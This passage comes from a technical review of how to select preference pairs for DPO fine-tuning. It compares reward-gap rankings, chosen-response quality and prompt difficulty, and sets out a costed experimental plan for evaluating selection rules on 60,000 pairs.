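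LossDiff-IRM removes pairs from both ends of the implicit-gap ranking, including the end that Deng and colleagues keep. However, it keeps 64% of the pairs, while they keep 10%. The best 10% to train on alone may not all belong in the best 64%, because a pair's value depends on what else the model trains on. Six thousand clear examples of a preference may teach it quickly on their own but add little to 40,000 others that already show it.

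Qi and colleagues did not train on the pairs with the largest gaps, so we can't tell from their results whether those pairs would have worked better in their setting. One more run on each dataset would have tested this.

### Better chosen responses can pass for larger gaps

Pan and colleagues tested a different explanation for the success of large gaps. A gap can be large because the chosen response is very good or because the rejected one is very bad. They scored five responses to each prompt with a reward model, ranked them, and varied either the chosen or the rejected response while keeping the other fixed. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three seeds.

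| Chosen / rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Best / second best | 19.6% | 33.6% |
| Second worst / worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |
| Before DPO | 12.7% | 12.7% |

Pairing the best response with the second best instead of the worst lowered performance by 1.3 points on one dataset and 2.9 on the other. Keeping the worst response as rejected but replacing the best with the second worst lowered it by 5.7 and 10.7 points. Both changes shrink the gap, but the quality of the chosen response had a much larger effect than the quality of the rejected one.

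They then built six versions of UltraFeedback with different combinations of chosen quality and gap.

| Average score of chosen responses | Average external gap | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

The win rate falls as the score of the chosen responses falls, while the gap goes up and down. When the chosen responses were identical, a larger gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Pan and colleagues also report gains of 3.0 and 4.6 points from larger gaps at supposedly constant quality, but the pairs with larger gaps in those comparisons also had better chosen responses.

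Selection by external gap mixes the two effects. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses across a dataset. If both sets of scores have the same spread, the correlation between a pair's gap and its chosen response's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

If the chosen and rejected scores have equal variance and their correlation $\rho$ is 0.5, the correlation between the chosen score and the gap is also 0.5. If the scores also follow a normal distribution, keeping the 10% of pairs with the largest gaps raises the average chosen score by 0.88 standard deviations. A study that compares this selection with a random 10% would attribute the whole improvement to the gap, even if the better chosen responses produced most of it.

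Pan and colleagues support their results with theory. If chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Making bad rejected responses worse changes $\pi_l$ mainly where $\pi_w$ is already small, so it barely affects the probability of good answers. But chosen responses aren't more important in general, because $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ have equal and opposite effects on the log of their ratio. Changing the rejected responses from obvious failures to nearly good answers changes the ratio where $\pi_w$ is larger, which affects the probability of good answers more.

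They also prove that DPO with a small beta approximates supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses when those responses stay fixed and the policy keeps generating the rejected ones. This happens because a model's log-probability gradients average to zero over its own samples, so the gradient from the rejected responses mostly cancels. On UltraFeedback, supervised fine-tuning reached 35.8% and this form of DPO reached 37.6%. Both runs used the best of the five responses to each prompt as the chosen one, so the result may not carry over to ordinary datasets.

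These experiments provide little evidence about unreliable labels. The reward model ranked every pair, and even the smallest average gap was 1.34, so few pairs were ambiguous. Selecting pairs with large gaps could still help in ordinary datasets by removing wrong labels. The results do show that a study of gaps should report the quality of the chosen responses in each selection, or match the selections on that quality.

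### Easy pairs when the reward is exact

In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues instead remove errors in the reward by assuming an oracle reward model, whose scores are correct by definition. They call a pair easy if its external gap is large, and compare easy and hard pairs for training reward models, for DPO, and for GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

Easier pairs consistently gave better results, particularly with smaller starting models. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the compute. Adding noise to the reward estimates did not remove the advantage.

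If labels follow an exact reward, none are reversed, so cleaner labels can't be the only reason large gaps help. Even a correct label on a close pair may teach little of practical value, because preferring a slightly better response can improve an answer only slightly. The quality of the chosen responses also remains a possible explanation, since the pairs with the largest gaps under an exact reward tend to include the responses it scores highest.

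The study concerns external gaps, so it doesn't contradict rules that select pairs the model has yet to learn. A pair can be easy by the oracle's measure and still have a high loss. Huang and colleagues' rule selects pairs with a large external gap and a small implicit gap, and an oracle would make that selection more reliable.

### Difficult prompts

Differences between prompts can also look like an effect of pair difficulty. Xiao and colleagues measured a prompt's difficulty by sampling ten answers from the model and averaging their reward model scores. They classed the quarter of UltraFeedback prompts with the lowest averages as hard. For training, they sampled five answers per prompt and paired the best with the worst.

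They trained each model on the hard quarter and, separately, on three random samples of the same size from the other prompts. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate, followed by the raw win rate.

| Starting model | Hard prompts | Easier prompts, average |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 24.2 / 18.8 | 29.5 / 32.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 26.0 / 23.1 | 28.6 / 28.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 34.3 / 38.3 | 34.8 / 38.7 |

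Training on hard prompts gave the Tulu model clearly worse results than training on easier ones, although answer length accounts for more than half of the difference in raw win rate. Its answers averaged 1,502 characters after training on hard prompts and 2,112 after training on easier ones. Removing the hard quarter from the full dataset slightly improved both Tulu and Mistral.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did about equally well with both groups, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to its greater capacity. It has as many parameters as the Tulu model, so capacity here means skill acquired in earlier training rather than size. This result fits with Gao and colleagues, who found that stronger models can use more of the difficult data, and with Wibisono and colleagues, who found that easy pairs help small models most.

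Prompt difficulty was fairly stable across models. The rankings for two models had a correlation of 0.68. The hardest quarter for each model contained about 15,000 prompts, and more than 9,000 of these were the same for both, compared with about 3,800 expected by chance. A low average score can also reflect the reward model's tendencies, such as scoring short factual answers below long explanations.

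Hard prompts may do worse because even the best of five answers is poor, as Pan and colleagues' results suggest. Xiao and colleagues tried to fix this by using the best of 20 answers for the hardest prompts, or by taking the chosen answers from the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Neither improved the final model, nor did training from easy to hard prompts. Improving the chosen answers for only a minority of prompts may change the dataset too little, whereas Pan and colleagues improved them throughout. But the failure is also evidence that the quality of the chosen answers isn't the only factor.

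A pair-selection rule may mostly select certain prompts, which would confound comparisons with other rules. If small-gap pairs come disproportionately from hard prompts, their poor results may have little to do with the gap. Comparing several pairs for the same prompt would separate the effect of the gap from that of the prompt.

### A plan for comparing rules on 60,000 pairs

Suppose a developer has 60,000 labelled pairs and wants to compare ranking them by held-out loss, by signed implicit gap under a published model, and by external gap. All runs start from the same model and last one epoch unless stated otherwise.

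1. From each ranking, take the top 6,000 pairs, the bottom 6,000 and the middle 6,000. Record the average length, chosen score and prompt difficulty of each group.
2. Add two baselines, the full dataset and a random 6,000, with a new random draw for each seed.
3. Tune three learning rates and two values of beta separately for every group and baseline, using prompts that play no part in the final test.
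4. Train each with five seeds at its best setting.
5. Train the random group and the top group of each ranking for ten epochs, so that they get as many steps as the full dataset.
6. For the most successful ranking, train on the better half, the dropped half and a random half. If the dropped half does as well as the random half, the rule has not found bad pairs.
7. Divide the pairs into ten bands by the score of the chosen response and take the largest and smallest external gaps within each band. Any difference between these two groups can't come from chosen quality.
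8. Reverse a random 20% of the labels, rank the pairs again, and repeat the runs for the random group and both ends of each ranking.

Step 8 also allows a direct check without a judge. A random sample of 6,000 pairs should contain about 1,200 reversed labels. If the 6,000 pairs with the highest loss contain 3,000, selecting for high loss is largely selecting label errors, at least random ones. Biased labels, such as ones that always favour longer answers, need a separate test.

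For the final evaluation, two judges from different developers should compare the answers on at least 3,000 prompts, with and without length control. Averaging the five seeds for each prompt before resampling the prompts makes use of the pairing. The developer should name one main comparison in advance, because chance alone will often make the best of ten groups look significantly better than random.

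The compute needed for scoring depends on the ranking. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so training on one pair takes the equivalent of eight forward passes, six for the policy and two for the reference model. Scoring a pair with a published model and its reference takes four, so scoring the whole dataset takes about as much compute as half an epoch of training. Qi and colleagues' timings are consistent with this. Their process, excluding the 13 minutes or so needed to train on a tenth of the pairs, took about 56% as long as training on all of them.

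Scoring pairs with a reward model of similar size takes two passes per pair, which is as much compute as a quarter of an epoch of training. Held-out loss takes far more compute, because training the six scoring models takes three epochs and computing the losses takes the equivalent of about one more.

| Part of the plan | Runs | Cost in epochs on the full dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning the nine groups and the random baseline | 60 | 6 |
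| Tuning the full dataset | 6 | 6 |
| Final runs, groups and random baseline | 50 | 5 |
| Final runs, full dataset | 5 | 5 |
| Equal training steps | 4 | 4 |
| Better, dropped and random halves | 15 | 7.5 |
| Groups matched on chosen score | 10 | 1 |
| Reversed labels | 35 | 3.5 |
| Scoring, including new held-out losses after the reversal | – | 8.75 |

The plan totals about 47 epochs. Deng and colleagues needed nine hours on four A100 GPUs to train an 8B model on UltraFeedback for two epochs. At that speed, the plan would take about 840 GPU-hours, not counting the time to generate and judge answers.

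Comparisons of selection rules should also count the compute used for scoring. Training one model on the tenth of pairs with the lowest held-out loss takes about 4.1 epochs of compute in total, including scoring. That is enough for four runs on the full dataset with different learning rates. Selection by held-out loss therefore has to beat the best of those four runs to justify its compute, unless the developer can reuse the ranking for later models.
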